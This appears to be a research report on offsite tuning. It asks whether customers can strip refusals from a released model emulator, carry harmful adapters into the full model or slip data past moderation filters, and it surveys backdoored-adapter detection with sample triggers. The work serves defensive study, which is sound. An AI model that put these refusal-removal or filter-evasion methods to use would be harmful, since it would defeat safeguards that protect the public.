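Distillation makes the emulator's output more like the original model's, which gives honest customers a more accurate training signal. It also gives the emulator more of the original's knowledge and fluency, so a provider that improves the emulator for honest customers will usually also improve the model that a dishonest customer can keep.

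A provider could try to damage the copy only in areas where harmful use is likely. Xiao and colleagues' benchmarks mostly measure common sense, science facts and reading comprehension, so they would not show whether this had worked.

### How readily fine-tuning removes refusals

Researchers have repeatedly stripped small and medium-sized language models of their refusals. In one of the larger comparisons, *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five chat models with 2 to 13 billion parameters for five ordinary tasks, such as summarizing conversations. They repeated the training with different numbers of harmful examples mixed in, then tested each model on 700 harmful questions.

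The original models had attack success rates between 0% and 11.7%. Including 1,500 harmful examples in the training data raised the rates to between 40.6% and 64.0% for every model and task. Fewer examples had uneven effects. A hundred raised the rate for Gemma 2B to 51.1% on one task but only 10.4% on another, and never raised the rate for either Llama 2 model above 6%. In most cases the models learned their ordinary tasks as well as before, so a customer could have an unrestricted model that was still a useful product.

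Larger models do not appear to resist this better. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters. The original models refused every unsafe instruction in the test, and the fine-tuned ones refused about 1%.

Hosted fine-tuning services can screen training data, which can reduce the damage from harmful fine-tuning but doesn't reliably prevent it. Yang and colleagues ran their 1,500 harmful examples past five moderation tools. The worst tool caught only 602, and the best caught 1,108 and missed 392, or 26%. They then trained the models on just those 392 examples. The attack success rate for Mistral 7B rose to between 41% and 51%, nearly as high as with all 1,500. For the two Llama 2 models, it was between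 4% and 28%.

Harmless data can also weaken refusals, though researchers disagree about how much. Fraser and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of general-purpose questions and answers, leaving out the safety-related questions. They saved 150 versions of the models during training and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In every combination of model and data, training substantially increased the share of requests that the model fulfilled. The exact share was unstable. Two models whose training differed only in its random starting conditions fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests.

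A single safety test of a fine-tuned model could therefore be misleading. To find out what caused the damage, Fraser and colleagues also had one of the models answer the same training questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. The model lost much less of its safety, which suggests that the damage came mostly from the unfamiliar content or style of the human-written answers rather than from further training itself.

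*Safety Offset Learning*, published in October 2026, found a much smaller effect. A judge rated responses from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit help with a harmful request. After training on ordinary harmless data, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters averaged between 1.00 and 1.69 on three sets of harmful requests. The two studies used different models and measures, and their results may differ partly because Fraser and colleagues counted borderline requests, such as those for unqualified medical or legal advice, as harmful alongside requests involving serious crimes.

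The same October study also tested harmless-looking data designed to weaken refusals. A moderation tool flagged none of it, yet the averages rose to between 1.92 and 2.82. Openly harmful data weakened refusals more, with averages between 3.24 and 4.74. The harmless-looking data would be useful to someone trying to get past a hosted service's filters, but the holder of a released copy has no filter to evade and could use openly harmful data.

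Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can occasionally make it behave badly on other tasks too. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models to write insecure code and checked whether they began producing hostile or deceptive text on unrelated subjects. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, did so in both runs. The effect usually appeared after the model had mostly learned its task, so a careful customer could often avoid it by stopping early. An emulator with a few billion parameters seems unlikely to develop this problem, but one made from a very large model might.

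### Whether the end layers are enough

Lee and colleagues succeeded by training only the four lowest layers of complete models, which suggests that restricting a customer to training the adapter layers doesn't much limit what they can do to the copy. Dhoka and colleagues provide some evidence about training the last layers instead. They repaired their layer-dropped models either by training the last three layers or by adding small low-rank updates to every layer. The two methods worked about equally well on Llama-3.2-1B. On the other three models, training only the last layers recovered between 5 and 18 percentage points less of the original performance.

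Those repairs were meant to restore useful abilities, and removing refusals may take less training than relearning how to solve mathematics problems. More importantly, a customer who plans to keep the copy has no reason to follow the procedure. The provider won't accept changes to the "frozen" emulator, but its weights are on the customer's machines, and the customer can train all of them. Whether training the end layers is enough therefore matters only if the customer wants to return a harmful adapter.

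Such a customer may not need to train anything to remove the refusals. Yang and colleagues shifted their five models' internal states as they ran, without changing any weights, and attack success rates rose from 0–12% to 45–82%. Chhabra and Khalili found that refusals in their compressed models depended on a single direction in the internal state, much as in the originals. Removing that direction greatly increased the number of harmful requests the models answered. A compressed copy that still refuses is therefore probably vulnerable to the same kind of interference.

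### Defenses a provider could build in before release

Any protection for a released copy must already be in its weights. One approach is tamper-resistant training, in which the developer repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the model so that its safeguards survive them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that held through hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined that method and one other, and found that the original tests had overstated their durability because small changes in how the attack was run could defeat them.

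This approach is also harder to use in offsite tuning, because the customer wants a copy that is easy to fine-tune for honest purposes. Training that makes a model resist change in one area could distort the signal that the emulator gives the adapter in others, and the provider would find out only by testing returned adapters on the full model.

Another approach is to make refusals depend on more of the model. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) gradually remove the neurons most responsible for refusals during training, which forces the model to relearn the behavior elsewhere. In tests on four models, this made refusals more robust to targeted pruning and to the removal of a refusal direction, and reduced attack success rates by up to 90% for some attacks. Refusals that are spread out should also better survive the loss of some layers, but they may not withstand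 a customer who keeps training on harmful examples to remove them.

Azizi and colleagues tested a defense aimed at reduced depth. They safety-trained Huginn-0125, a model that repeats a block of layers up to 32 times, at randomly chosen depths. The model then helped with at most 4.0% of harmful requests at any depth, compared with up to 19.4% after ordinary safety training. Its accuracy at full depth did not fall. A provider might do something similar by including layer-dropped versions of its model in safety training, though nobody seems to have tried this with an emulator. This would address the effect of compression on refusals, but not the problem of fine-tuning.

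Removing dangerous abilities is more promising than protecting refusals, because fine-tuning can't easily recover what a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for several 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than earlier defenses had withstood, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

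This protection should carry over to an emulator, which can't inherit knowledge that the full model lacks. However, the provider must filter the data before pretraining, so the method can't be applied to an existing model, and honest customers working in the filtered field also lose the knowledge. Filtering is also poorly suited to harms that rely on general skills, because no filter could remove the ability to write a fraudulent email and leave a model that writes good ordinary ones.

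A provider might instead remove harmful abilities from the copy alone and keep the full model intact. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers some support for this idea. The researchers pruned weights involved in producing harmful answers, then disabled the models' refusals to see whether the harmful answers would return. The reduction in harmful answers persisted in an instruction-tuned Llama model and in versions of OLMo with more safety training, but not in Mistral-Instruct or an earlier-stage version of OLMo. Even where it persisted, a customer could try to restore the missing ability by fine-tuning, which is a much stronger test than disabling refusals.

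Since none of these defenses is dependable, a provider should also find out what would happen if they failed. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested this by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned version performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models. These findings contributed to the decision to release.

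This kind of test suits offsite tuning well. The provider has the copy before anyone else, can attack it with more computing power and expertise than most customers have, and needs to repeat the test only when it builds a new emulator. But the test doesn't protect the copy, and its result can go out of date, because a customer who receives the copy today can attack it later with better fine-tuning methods.

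### How much harm the copy adds

An emulator stripped of its refusals adds little unless it is more capable than the open-weight models, and by late 2026 the best of those were only some months behind the strongest proprietary models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, an older open model with 671 billion parameters. A customer who uses an open model also doesn't have to sign a contract or reveal their identity to a provider.

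For most emulators, the added harm is probably small. The distilled copies in Xiao and colleagues' experiments lost more than a quarter of the full model's advantage over guessing on HellaSwag, and the worst copy lost almost all of it. If emulators of modern models lose a similar share, which is far from certain, an emulator of a proprietary model only slightly better than open models would usually be worse than those models. Specialist training data could reverse this. For example, an emulator of a model trained on unpublished virology research could be mediocre in general and still be the best available source on that subject.

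An emulator that kept a third of a trillion-parameter model would have roughly 330 billion parameters, more than one of the two models that Schreiber and Goldstein found most prone to broad misalignment. Few customers could train such a copy on their own machines. To make it practical, a provider would have to compress it much further, which would probably make it less dangerous. The customers who could handle the larger version would mostly be big organizations with their own data centers, including governments, and they are also the best equipped to strip its refusals.

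## Experiments on carrying a trained change into a larger model

A customer who wants the provider's full model to stop refusing can train an adapter only on the released emulator. The attack works if the adapter has the same effect in the full model. Several groups have tested this kind of transfer on ordinary tasks and found that most of the benefit usually carries over. The evidence for refusals is indirect and comes mainly from experiments that moved safety-related changes between complete models.

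### How much of an ordinary task carries over

The results on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, are typical. Xiao and colleagues found that GPT2-XL answered 23.0% of the questions correctly before tuning, 28.2% with an adapter trained on the released copy, and 30.0% after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. The adapter therefore achieved 74% of the gain from full fine-tuning (5.2 of 7.0 points). Averaged over all eight question-answering tests, the share was 80% for GPT2-XL and 88% for OPT-1.3B.

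Some of the shortfall may come from limiting training to the adapter rather than from the emulator. The adapter covers only four layers, while ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer. When the researchers trained only the end layers and froze the rest, the results still fell short of full fine-tuning, and training more of the end layers did little to close the gap.

The improvement also depends on the type of adapter. Before tuning, GPT2-XL had a perplexity of 20.44 on Wikipedia text. A LoRA adapter lowered this to 14.84, slightly better than the 14.94 achieved by training whole layers. A smaller adapter, which changed only the constants that each layer adds to its results, lowered it only to 18.75. A provider that accepted only this last kind of adapter might limit the harm adapters could do, but would lose about two-thirds of the improvement.

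### Better emulators

Later methods change how the provider builds the emulator, and most of them carry over more of the gain.

*CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) chooses which layers to drop by comparing their outputs. It groups the most similar neighboring layers until the number of clusters matches the number of layers wanted, then keeps only the central layer of each cluster. The copy repeats the remaining layers to fill the gaps, so it is as deep as the original but has fewer distinct weights. Nearly all of the benefit comes from this repetition. OPT-1.3B with the adapter averaged 48.4% on the eight tests with repetition and 46.2% without it, which is no better than the 46.5% from dropping layers at even intervals.

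In *ScaleOT*, Yao, Tan and colleagues first work out which of the model's layers matter most. They repeatedly swap about half of the layers for small substitute networks and compare the results, raising a layer's importance when it appears in the better combinations and lowering it when it appears in the worse ones. They train the substitutes at the same time, then build the emulator by replacing the least important quarter of the layers with them. They also simplify the attention weights in the remaining frozen layers. These weights control how the model combines information from different words.

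GradOT keeps every layer and simplifies the matrices inside the frozen layers. It selects the simplifications that should least disturb the training signal reaching the adapter.

The table shows average accuracy on the eight tests for OPT-1.3B. The untouched model averaged 42.5% and the fully fine-tuned model 49.9%.

| Emulator | Trained copy | Full model with adapter | Share of the fine-tuning gain |
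|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly dropped layers | 43.2% | 46.5% | 54% |
| Evenly dropped layers, distilled | 46.6% | 49.0% | 88% |
| CRaSh | 43.6% | 48.4% | 79% |
| ScaleOT | 46.2% | 49.9% | 101% |
| GradOT | 45.0% | 49.8% | 99% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the emulators differ in size. GradOT kept about 60% of the middle layers' parameters, while dropping layers at even intervals kept 40%. Still, the best methods lose almost nothing, and they are getting faster. Yao and colleagues report that building an emulator of OPT-1.3B took 60 hours with the original distillation method and 10 minutes with GradOT.

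The improvement also appears in larger models. LLaMA-7B averaged 49.8% without tuning, 55.3% with an adapter trained on an emulator made by dropping layers at even intervals, 57.1% with CRaSh, and 58.2% with either ScaleOT or GradOT. The 55.3% average uses the SciQ score of 93.5% that Zhang and colleagues reported. The two later papers list that score as 83.5%, probably a copying error. None of these comparisons includes a fully fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, so they don't show what share of the gain from full fine-tuning carried over.

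### What this means for a harmful adapter

When Yao and colleagues added the attention simplification to ScaleOT's emulator of GPT2-XL, the trained emulator's average accuracy fell by 3.5 points, from 48.5% to 45.0%, but the full model with the adapter lost only 0.8 points. Weakening the emulator therefore helps a provider worried about customers who keep it. But if harmful changes behave like ordinary ones, it will not keep them out of the full model when a customer sends back a harmful adapter.

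Zhang and colleagues cut the 32-layer OPT-6.7B to six layers and trained four of them, and the resulting adapter still improved the full model. When they kept 50% to 60% of the layers, the adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning.

The trained copy can also score higher than the full model does with the same adapter. In the version of CRaSh without repeated layers, the trained copy of OPT-1.3B scored 24.3% on WebQuestions, while the full model with that adapter scored 17.7%, still far above the untouched model's 4.6%. A customer with a harmful adapter might similarly find that the copy complies with almost every request but the full model still refuses some.

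CRaSh and ScaleOT also change which layers the customer trains. Xiao and colleagues' design doesn't let the customer train the middle of the model, where the layers that matter most for refusals seem to be. CRaSh spreads the trainable layers evenly through the copy, and ScaleOT uses the most important layer in each quarter of the model. In a 32-layer model, the second quarter (layers 8 to 15) contains the whole block that Zong and colleagues found most effective at producing refusals. A customer using either variant might therefore be able to change some of those layers directly.

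### What GradOT shows about gradients

GradOT is the only one of these methods with a mathematical argument for why the adapter should transfer. It treats compression as a change δ to the weights w of the frozen layers. If ℓ is the loss, the gradient after compression is approximately

∇ℓ(w + δ) ≈ ∇ℓ(w) + Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the error in the gradient is about Hδ. For each matrix it compresses, GradOT looks for the simplification with the lowest score:

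score = ‖Hδ‖₁ − λ(∇ℓ(w) · δ)

The first term adds up the sizes of the errors in the gradient. The second term estimates how much the compression raises the loss, and it has a minus sign because the provider wants the copy to perform badly. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

This approximation guides the compression but does not prove that a trained adapter will work in the full model. It assumes δ is small, although GradOT removes 30% to 40% of the parameters. It also handles each matrix separately, because calculating the combined effect on the adapter would take too much memory. Like the first-order argument about harmful changes, it describes the gradient at the start of training and is of little use for predicting where many steps will lead.

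The experimental support for the score is modest. Yao and colleagues replaced the score with ordinary compression, first for the attention matrices and then for the rest. On OpenBookQA, the full model's accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.0 points. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, it rose by 1.3 points in one case and fell by 1.8 in the other. GradOT clearly works, but preserving gradients may not be the main reason.

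Putting too much weight on a bad copy eventually spoils the transfer. Raising λ for the non-attention matrices from zero to 1,000 lowered the trained copy's score on OpenBookQA from 29.6% to 24.6% and the full model's from 33.0% to 26.4%. Blocking harmful adapters this way would also remove most of the benefit honest customers get from theirs.

Another possible explanation for the good results is that fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly. Zhang and colleagues and Yao and colleagues each compared two versions of the full model, one with an adapter trained on the copy and one after ordinary fine-tuning. The two sets of weights lay in the same region of low loss, and Zhang and colleagues could gradually blend one into the other without the model performing badly at any point. Neither group tested harmful examples, but if fine-tuning on them also makes only a small change, a rough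 training signal may be enough to produce most of it.

### Training on a pruned model

The models in these experiments had at most 13 billion parameters. A related method called LoRAM shows that a change can carry over to a much larger one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Train Small, Infer Large*, designed it to save memory, but its procedure closely resembles offsite tuning:

1. The publisher removes many of the model's weights.
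2. The publisher briefly trains the pruned model on general text, to bring it back into line with the original.
3. The user trains a low-rank update on the pruned model.
4. The user enlarges the update to fit the original model, filling the missing positions with zeros, and adds it to the original weights.

Suppose a matrix has four rows and the publisher removes rows 2 and 4. The user trains an update for the remaining two-row matrix. When the user expands the update to four rows, the trained values go into rows 1 and 3, and rows 2 and 4 of the original matrix stay unchanged. The finished model therefore runs with the weights in rows 2 and 4, which were absent during training.

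The largest experiments used LLaMA-2-70B. Pruning the model and storing its remaining weights at lower precision reduced the memory needed for the weights by a factor of about 13. The original model solved 52.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With the enlarged update from training on a collection of general instructions, the full model solved 57.2%. A 13-billion-parameter model trained directly on the same instructions solved 36.7%.

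The gains were much smaller on other tests. On MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, versions of LoRAM raised the 70B model's score by at most 0.2 points. On six common-sense tests, the average rose from 68.7% to 69.1%, well within the margin of error. Scores on mathematics problems like those in GSM8K may rise more because the training examples teach the model to set out its reasoning.

Some of the benefit of training also seems to be lost when the update is enlarged. On instructions unlike the training data, the 70B model with the enlarged update had a higher perplexity than a 70B model trained directly, though a lower one than the directly trained 13B model. The newer LLaMA-3.1-70B with an enlarged update, however, beat its directly trained counterpart on MathQA and on one measure of programming ability.

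LoRAM scored about the same on GSM8K when it removed weights at random (57.6%) as when it selected them by importance, although careful selection did give the 70B model a lower perplexity. Zhang and colleagues also tested the procedure with steps left out. Using the update in the pruned model, without restoring the missing weights, gave worse results for all four kinds of pruning they tried. Skipping the brief training on general text also gave worse results. With LLaMA-3.1-70B, 200 steps of that training, on about 13 million tokens (words or word fragments), were enough for the method to work.

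At the most extreme setting, which reduced memory use by a factor of nearly 29, pruning alone raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2-70B to 622, so the pruned model could no longer produce sensible text. The full model with an update trained at that setting had a perplexity of about 2.5, but much of this difference reflects the quality of the original weights. On several practical tasks, particularly programming, the improvement from training was smaller at this setting than at less extreme ones.

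Unlike offsite tuning, LoRAM lets the user train an update for every layer, including the middle ones. A provider that adopted it for proprietary models would therefore let users change the layers on which refusals seem to depend most. The main experiments tested mathematics, common sense and programming, so they don't show whether an update that weakens refusals would still do so in the larger model.

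### Moving safety between related models

Two other groups have moved changes that affect refusals directly. Both aimed to restore the safety of fine-tuned models, and both moved the change between complete models of the same size.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, started with a safety-trained model and fine-tuned a copy of it on harmful questions and answers. They then subtracted the harmful copy's weights from the original's:

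Δ = θ_safe − θ_harmful

They called the result a safety vector and added it to other models built on the same base. One of these, a version of Llama-3-8B that another developer had fine-tuned for programming, gave unsafe answers to 80.2% of harmful requests. Adding the vector to its attention weights lowered that rate to 2.9%, but also lowered its average score on two programming tests from 67.4% to 63.2%. With a separate vector for each model family, the same approach lowered the unsafe rate of a Qwen programming model from 32.4% to 5.4% and that of a Mistral model from 64.8% to 15.0%.

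When the researchers added the vector without adjusting its size, the programming model's unsafe rate stayed essentially the same, at 80.6%. Its programming scores didn't change at all, which suggests that the vector was too small to have any effect. Their full method scales the vector to a fixed proportion of the change that fine-tuning had made to the model, then reduces it in layers where the two changes overlap. They trained the harmful copy using a simplified version of training that treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights. When they used ordinary training instead, the scaled vector lowered the unsafe rate only to 63.7%.

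In the same tests, an older technique that adds a similar vector more simply made the programming model very safe but raised a medical model's unsafe rate from 8.3% to 23.3%. Safety-related changes can evidently transfer between related models, but a change that makes one model safer may make another less safe.

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) found that their safety changes needed much less adjustment. They slightly weakened a model's safety, then trained a low-rank adapter that made the weakened model imitate the original. They kept only the parts of the adapter in layers that responded more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. They could then add these parts to any fine-tuned version of the same model, using one adjustable number per layer to set their strength.

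The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for four harmless tasks. The average attack success rate was 32.2% for the original models, 39.9% after fine-tuning and 28.4% with the safety adapter. Accuracy on the tasks stayed at about 90%. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also tried the adapter without adjusting its strength. On one set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 36.0%, compared with 34.6% after adjustment, so the unadjusted adapter achieved about 90% of the reduction. The benefit varied between models and was only 4.4 points for Llama-3-8B.

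### Reversing the sign

Wu and colleagues' safety vector is a harmful fine-tuning change with its sign reversed, so subtracting it from the safety-trained model gives exactly the harmful copy. If adding the vector makes a related model refuse more, subtracting it might well make that model refuse less. This must be true for a small enough change, because the first-order effects of Δ and −Δ are opposite.

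The changes in these experiments were not small, and reversing a large change need not produce the opposite effect. Wu and colleagues found that strengthening the safety vector lowered the programming model's unsafe rate only up to a point, after which the rate rose again. A few harmful examples can undo extensive safety training, so removing refusals may be easier than restoring them. That is a reason to expect the reversed change to work, but neither group tested the harmful direction on a related model.

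If it does work, scaling would not be much of an obstacle to an attacker, because a customer can multiply the weight difference by any number before sending the adapter back. Choosing the number would be harder, since the attacker can't test it on the full model. Too small a change might do nothing, and too large a change might break the model and alert the provider.

If compression has already removed the copy's refusals, harmful training may produce little change to carry into the larger model. One of these experiments is consistent with this. When Wu and colleagues stopped the harmful fine-tuning before their copy had become very harmful, the resulting vector did little to improve safety.

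These experiments differ from offsite tuning in two important ways. Safety changes were transferred between models with the same number of layers, all intact, whereas an emulator lacks many of the full model's middle layers. The changes also covered different layers. One version of the safety vector altered only the middle eight of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, which the customer can't alter in Xiao and colleagues' design, and still lowered the programming model's unsafe rate to 1.9%.

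Harmful training can also carry over through data. Researchers used a 7-billion-parameter model to choose training examples that weaken refusals, and the same examples weakened refusals in models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. Only the examples were transferred, so each larger model still had to be trained on them. With hosted fine-tuning, an attacker could use a small open model to prepare data for a large proprietary one. In offsite tuning, the provider never trains on the customer's examples, so for that setting the result suggests only that models of different sizes are vulnerable to similar training data.

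A small unsafe model can also influence a larger one during text generation, but this requires access to the larger model's output probabilities.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have measured a model's refusals before and after plugging in an adapter trained on an emulator. The papers on CRaSh, ScaleOT and GradOT report accuracy and perplexity, and they mostly use OPT and the first LLaMA models, which had no refusal training. Existing evidence shows that ordinary skills carry over from a reduced model to the full one, and that safety-related changes carry over between complete models. Nobody has shown that a safety-related change carries over from a reduced model to the full one.

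The experiment would not be difficult. It needs open models that reliably refuse harmful requests, preferably from at least two families and in two sizes, such as 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each model, researchers would build emulators that keep perhaps a quarter, half or three-quarters of the middle layers, distilling some on general text alone and others on text that includes refusals. They should also include ScaleOT or GradOT, because a method that transfers ordinary skills better may also transfer harmful changes better.

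They would then train several kinds of adapter on each emulator:

- **Harmless:** medical records or general instructions, to represent the careless customer.
- **Openly harmful:** harmful requests with answers that comply.
- **Mixed:** a real task with some harmful examples added, to represent a customer with something to hide.
- **Random:** no training, only random changes of the same size as the trained ones, to show how much damage any disturbance would do.

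The researchers should train harmful adapters in both whole-layer and low-rank forms. They should choose training settings using only the emulator, as Xiao and colleagues did.

Five measurements would separate the possible causes of a change in refusals:

| Model | Adapter | What the measurement gives |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | Original | The starting point |
| Released copy | Original | The effect of compression alone |
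| Released copy | Trained on the copy | What the customer sees |
| Full model | Trained on the copy | The risk to the provider |
| Full model | Trained in the full model | What the same training could do without an emulator |

The most useful result would be the share of the harmful effect that carries over. If A is the attack success rate, this is

share = (A_plugged − A_start) / (A_direct − A_start)

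where A_plugged is the rate for the full model with the adapter trained on the copy, and A_direct is the rate when the same layers are trained in the full model. Suppose the full model starts at 2%, rises to 32% with the customer's adapter and would have risen to 62% with direct training. The share is then 30/60, or 50%. The researchers could calculate the same share for accuracy on an ordinary task and compare the two. If 90% of the medical skill carried over but only 10% of the harmful effect did, offsite tuning would offer some natural protection. If the shares were similar, a provider would have to assume that a harmful adapter works about as well as a useful one.

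For the harmless adapters, the difference between A_plugged and A_direct would be more informative than the share, because A_direct may be close to the starting point. If A_plugged were consistently higher than A_direct, that would mean errors in the emulator weaken refusals in ways that ordinary fine-tuning would not.

Researchers should score the answers with more than one judge and check some by hand. Wang and colleagues used one automatic judge, which rated about 43% of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's answers as harmful. A different judge, used on a sample of requests from the same test sets, found only 80 harmful answers in 2,400, or about 3%. Researchers should also count incoherent answers separately from refusals, include harmless requests that sound dangerous, and repeat the training with different random seeds.

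Such a measurement would be much more reliable than my guess, but the available evidence favors at least partial transfer when the copy still refuses harmful requests before training.

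## Experiments on judging an adapter from its weights alone

Once a customer returns an adapter, the provider can inspect the weight difference before running the model. This takes little compute and doesn't require guessing a backdoor's trigger. In published tests, detectors have caught anywhere from none to all of the harmful adapters. Those that caught all of them had been given labeled examples of the same attacks beforehand. No published test appears to have used adapters from offsite tuning.

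### What a weight difference contains

The simplest measurement is the size of the change in the adapter's weights, usually computed as the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm mostly reflects how much the customer trained the adapter and reveals little about what the adapter does.

Singular values describe the shape of the change. It is possible to write any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

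ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and adds to the output in one direction, u. Its singular value, σ, is its strength, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

Two updates can have the same size but different singular values. In an invented example, update P has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and update Q has rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2). They differ by one minus sign, and both have size √10, or about 3.16. P triples the input (1, 1) to (3, 3) but leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Q stretches every input by √5, so its singular values are both about 2.24.

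| Statistic | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Singular values | 3 and 1 | 2.24 and 2.24 |
| Largest singular value as a share of their sum | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Stable rank | 1.11 | 2.00 |

Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the sum of all the singular values, and it rises as the shares become more even. Stable rank is the squared size divided by the square of the largest singular value, and it is a rough count of the directions with large singular values. A backdoor is often a simple rule that links a trigger to a response, so it might make an update more like P, with most of the change in one direction.

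A rank-16 update has at most 16 nonzero singular values, however large the matrix, while an update to a whole layer can have thousands. The provider can find the rank-16 update's nonzero singular values from a 16-by-16 matrix, without multiplying the factors B and A together.

The provider can also list the words that best match an output direction u. A language model chooses its next word by comparing its internal state with a stored list of numbers for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and the provider can compare u with the same lists. The matches show which words the update affects, but not whether it makes them more or less likely, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the piece unchanged.

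In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found that the strongest directions often correspond to behavior a model has just learned. They took the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, then recorded how closely the model's internal state matched each direction during ordinary conversations. Their method raised an alarm whenever a match fell outside the recorded range. On backdoored models, it caught between 93% and 100% of responses to the trigger in eight of nine set-ups, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. It caught only 67% in the ninth, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations.

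This method monitors a model in use, so it would not help a provider decide whether to plug in an adapter. It cannot raise an alarm until somebody uses the trigger. It also widens the recorded range after each alarm, so the provider would have to act on the first one. The method detected broader changes less consistently. On three models that developers had trained to forget a subject, it flagged between 36% and 95% of responses about that subject.

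### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

If the provider has examples of backdoored and harmless adapters, it can train a classifier to tell them apart. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) assembled 13,300 adapters for this purpose in *PEFTGuard*. Their classifier, a small neural network, takes as input the adapter's updates to two of the attention matrices in every layer. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, that is 64 matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

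The classifier was 98.3% to 100% accurate on new adapters for that model across 11 combinations of training data and attack. It reached 97% accuracy on one type of attack after training on only 100 adapters.

The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar adapters. Sun and colleagues trained it on ordinary LoRA adapters, then tested it on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was zero. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful adapter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Zero means that the classifier gave every harmless adapter a higher score than every harmful one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters instead was right every time, so the weights of those adapters did contain enough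 information to identify the harmful ones.

The classifier was also inaccurate on unfamiliar types of trigger. The researchers trained it on one of four types and tested it on the others. In 11 of the 12 pairings, its accuracy was between 50% and 64%. Its AUROC was usually much better, at between 0.66 and 0.97, so it often ranked the adapters fairly well but put the threshold between harmful and harmless in the wrong place. Training on three types and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. A provider should therefore collect examples of as many kinds of attack as it can.

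Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used far less information. They took one layer and computed five statistics for each of its four attention matrices:

- the largest singular value
- the size of the update
- the largest singular value's share of the sum
- the entropy
- the kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme entries dominate

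A simple classifier, logistic regression, combined the 20 numbers into one score. The researchers built a separate classifier for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained each one on 400 harmless adapters and 100 backdoored ones. All three classifiers made no errors on 50 new harmless adapters and 50 new backdoored ones.

The adapters were new, but every backdoor used one of two triggers that had also appeared in the training examples, the fragment "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". No single statistic would have been enough for all three models. Size was the weakest, with an average AUROC of about 0.6. The most useful was kurtosis for Llama, entropy for Gemma and the largest share for Qwen. A provider would therefore need to build a new set of labeled adapters for each model it offers.

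The same researchers also tried reading the backdoor directly. Their backdoored adapters made the model output "HACKED", so they translated the strongest direction of one matrix into words and looked for forms of "hack" among the top 20. If none appeared, they recorded a rank of 21. The average rank was 4.75 when 5% of the training examples were poisoned, but 20.35 at 1%, close to the 21.0 for harmless adapters. The classifier could evidently use patterns in the numbers that a person would not find by reading the words.

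### Detecting a loss of refusals

A customer who wants the full model to answer anything may not bother with a trigger. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to see whether their weights would reveal this kind of training. Ten were harmless and were trained to imitate good answers. Fourteen were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight learned to prefer more harmful answers and six less helpful ones. For another ten, Paul skipped training and wrote a direction computed from the model's internal states straight into the adapter's weights. The remaining four came from an earlier pilot.

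A logistic regression separated every pair of categories perfectly, using statistics like those above and a measure of how closely each adapter's directions matched the average harmless adapter. The regression's score for how far an adapter had drifted from the harmless ones had a rank correlation of 0.72, across 24 adapters, with the share of harmful requests the model answered. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two measures put the adapters in the same order, and 0 would mean their orders were unrelated.

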